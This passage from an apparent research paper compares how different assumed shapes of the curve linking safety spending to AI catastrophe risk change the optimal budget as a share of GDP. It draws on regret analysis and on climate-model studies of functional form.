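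Part of the gap between the two calibrations comes from using different incomes as the base. Shulman and Thornley propose spending by the American government, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner divide the cost by world consumption. Gilson puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. With American GDP as the base, β is about 37 instead of 86.7, spending 1 percent of GDP removes about 31 percent of the risk, and the slope is about 11 times Jones's.

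Gan's calibration is hard to add to the table because it uses shares of a laboratory's compute, which have no fixed equivalent in GDP. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which concerns the verification of limits on AI development, uses the same learning equation and productivity, so the match between the papers is not independent evidence. In the paper on racing labs, Gan describes the calibration as an illustrative scenario, not a causal estimate from observed AI outcomes.

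The economist Robert Barro ran into the same difficulty in a model of environmental disasters. He found that the best investment in prevention could be a significant share of GDP, but that two key parameters were "yet to be pinned down": the baseline probability of disaster and the proportional effect of investment on that probability.

### Whether to spend more, and how much more

The next table combines the two disagreements by giving the best budget for three curve shapes and two slopes. Spending again starts at 0.1 percent of GDP, but marginal utility now declines. A current risk of 10 percent makes the expected loss ten times as large.

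| Slope | Current risk (%) | Power law (% of GDP) | Exponential (% of GDP) | Exponential, half removable (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Jones's baseline | 10 | 0.4 | 25 | 16 |
| β = 86.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| β = 86.7 | 10 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

All three budgets are below today's spending in the first row and above it in the other rows. The slope and the size of the risk therefore determine whether society should spend more, and the curve's shape determines how much more. The shape changes the budget by a factor of 60 at Jones's slope and a risk of 10 percent, but only by a factor of two or three at the steeper slope.

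Which disagreement matters more depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to add $1 billion to a safety budget mostly needs to know the slope. Choosing between 1 and 10 percent of GDP requires knowing the curve over that whole range, which can't be inferred from an accurate slope at 0.1 percent of GDP.

With a risk of 1 percent, an extra dollar is worth spending only if spending removes risk at a rate of at least 8.3 percent of the total per 1 percent of GDP. The rate in Jones's baseline is below this threshold, and the rate with β = 86.7 is far above it. The minimum risk that justifies an extra dollar is about 0.1 percent with β = 86.7, 2.4 percent in Jones's baseline and 4.2 percent with β = 2. Every calibration in the earlier table therefore supports spending more than now if the one-time risk is 5 percent or more.

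On a convex curve, the return on the next dollar is enough to determine whether to raise or cut the budget. With increasing returns, as in the earlier logistic example, a large program may still be worthwhile even if the next dollar is unprofitable. If the next dollar is profitable, spending slightly more is better than keeping the current budget, although on an S-shaped curve cutting the budget to zero could occasionally be better than either. The advice also assumes that more safety spending never raises risk.

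### The cost of assuming the wrong curve

A planner who cannot tell which curve is right can still calculate the cost of choosing the wrong budget. The next table does this for the matched example with η = 0.1 and constant marginal utility. Each row is a budget, and each column is a curve that might be the true one. Each cell gives the extra cost of that budget under that curve, in percent of GDP a year. The extra cost is spending plus expected loss at that budget, minus the lowest total possible under that curve.

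| Budget (% of GDP) | Power law | Exponential | Half removable | Logistic | Backstop-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (today) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.81 | below 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 2.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 5.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

Keeping today's budget is the most costly choice on four of the five curves. The exception is the power law, where spending 5.7 percent of GDP is worse. No budget between 1 and 3 percent of GDP is optimal on every curve, but none costs more than about 2.5 percent of GDP above the optimum on any of them.

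The best budget is about 1.8 percent of GDP if the planner considers the five curves equally likely, and about 2.1 percent if the planner wants to minimize the largest possible extra cost. Decision theorists call the extra cost *regret* and the second rule *minimax regret*.

Lashkari suggested a different kind of caution in his discussion of Jones's paper. His planner considers a set of possible probabilities of catastrophe and chooses the action that does best under the worst of them. In this example, the power law is the worst case for any budget above today's, because spending lowers the risk least under it. The planner therefore spends 0.96 percent of GDP, about half as much as under minimax regret. The minimax-regret budget is larger because it also takes into account the loss from spending too little if the risk is cheap to reduce.

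Climate economists have applied minimax regret on a much larger scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Lisa Rennels and colleagues took 100 model structures from the literature, found the best policy for each, and tested each policy in all 100. The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminates emissions by 2050. The policy chosen by treating every structure as equally likely eliminates them nearly thirty years later.

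The difference arises because emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon more than the best amount causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much less. Most of the highest regrets occur when warming permanently slows economic growth, so the damage accumulates. In the five-curve example, minimax regret raises the budget by much less, from 1.8 to 2.1 percent of GDP, because overspending is also costly when the logistic curve is right.

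### Tests of functional form in climate models

Most published tests of functional form concern climate damage curves, which relate warming to economic harm. These tests show how a curve's shape can affect policy, but damage curves don't describe the effect of spending on warming.

Perrissin Fabert, Espagne and colleagues (2013) provide the closest precedent for a matched comparison in *The comparative impact of Integrated Assessment Models' structures on optimal mitigation policies*. They built a model with switchable parts and compared the versions using what they call an equivalence criterion. In one version, damage rises with the square of warming, while in another it follows a straight line plus a logistic jump around a threshold temperature. They also varied whether rapid emissions cuts cost extra, whether the planner faces uncertainty, and whether the planner can revise the policy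 after learning more.

With quadratic damage, changing the other features made little difference to the best policy. With the logistic jump, the best strategies contrasted across versions of the model, and precautionary behavior appeared only in this case. The jump also means that a numerical search can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so the researchers ran the model from many starting points. A planner facing a logistic hazard curve has the same problem when more than one budget satisfies the first-order condition.

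Other studies also find large effects. IPCC (2007), citing 1995 work by Peck and Teisberg, reported that the timing of emissions cuts depends even more on the curvature of the damage function than on the ultimate level of damage. Smooth curves favor postponing cuts because the damage from additional emissions grows slowly for several decades. In *As Bad as it Gets*, replacing a linear damage function with one that rises with the fourth power of pollution increased the estimated harm from a ton of carbon more than tenfold. Dietz and Stern used DICE to show that strong emissions controls are optimal if damage is more convex, climate change affects growth, and the model gives more weight to climate risk. Because they changed all three together, their result does not isolate the effect of convexity.

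Researchers have tested abatement costs, the part of a climate model most like a hazard curve, much less. Rennels and colleagues compared five damage functions but found so few usable abatement cost functions that they could vary only how negative emissions (removing carbon from the air) were treated.

*Baumol's Climate Disease* (2023) replaces DICE's power function for abatement costs with a logistic approximation, and reports that its main findings did not change in sensitivity tests on those costs. But the logistic function follows the original cost curve over a range of emissions cuts, while the five hazard curves above agree only at today's budget, so they can diverge much more.

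For AI, the nearest equivalent is a set of tests in Gan's paper on allocating compute. In each test, Gan changes an assumption, then adjusts the productivity of safety research so that the model still matches the AI Futures Project's judgment about risk after a pause. Across the tests, the probability of catastrophe varies more than the comparisons between policies, such as whether safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Gan's versions of the model are more alike to begin with than the five curves are, because Gan matches them on the effect of a full year's pause rather than on the return to one more dollar.
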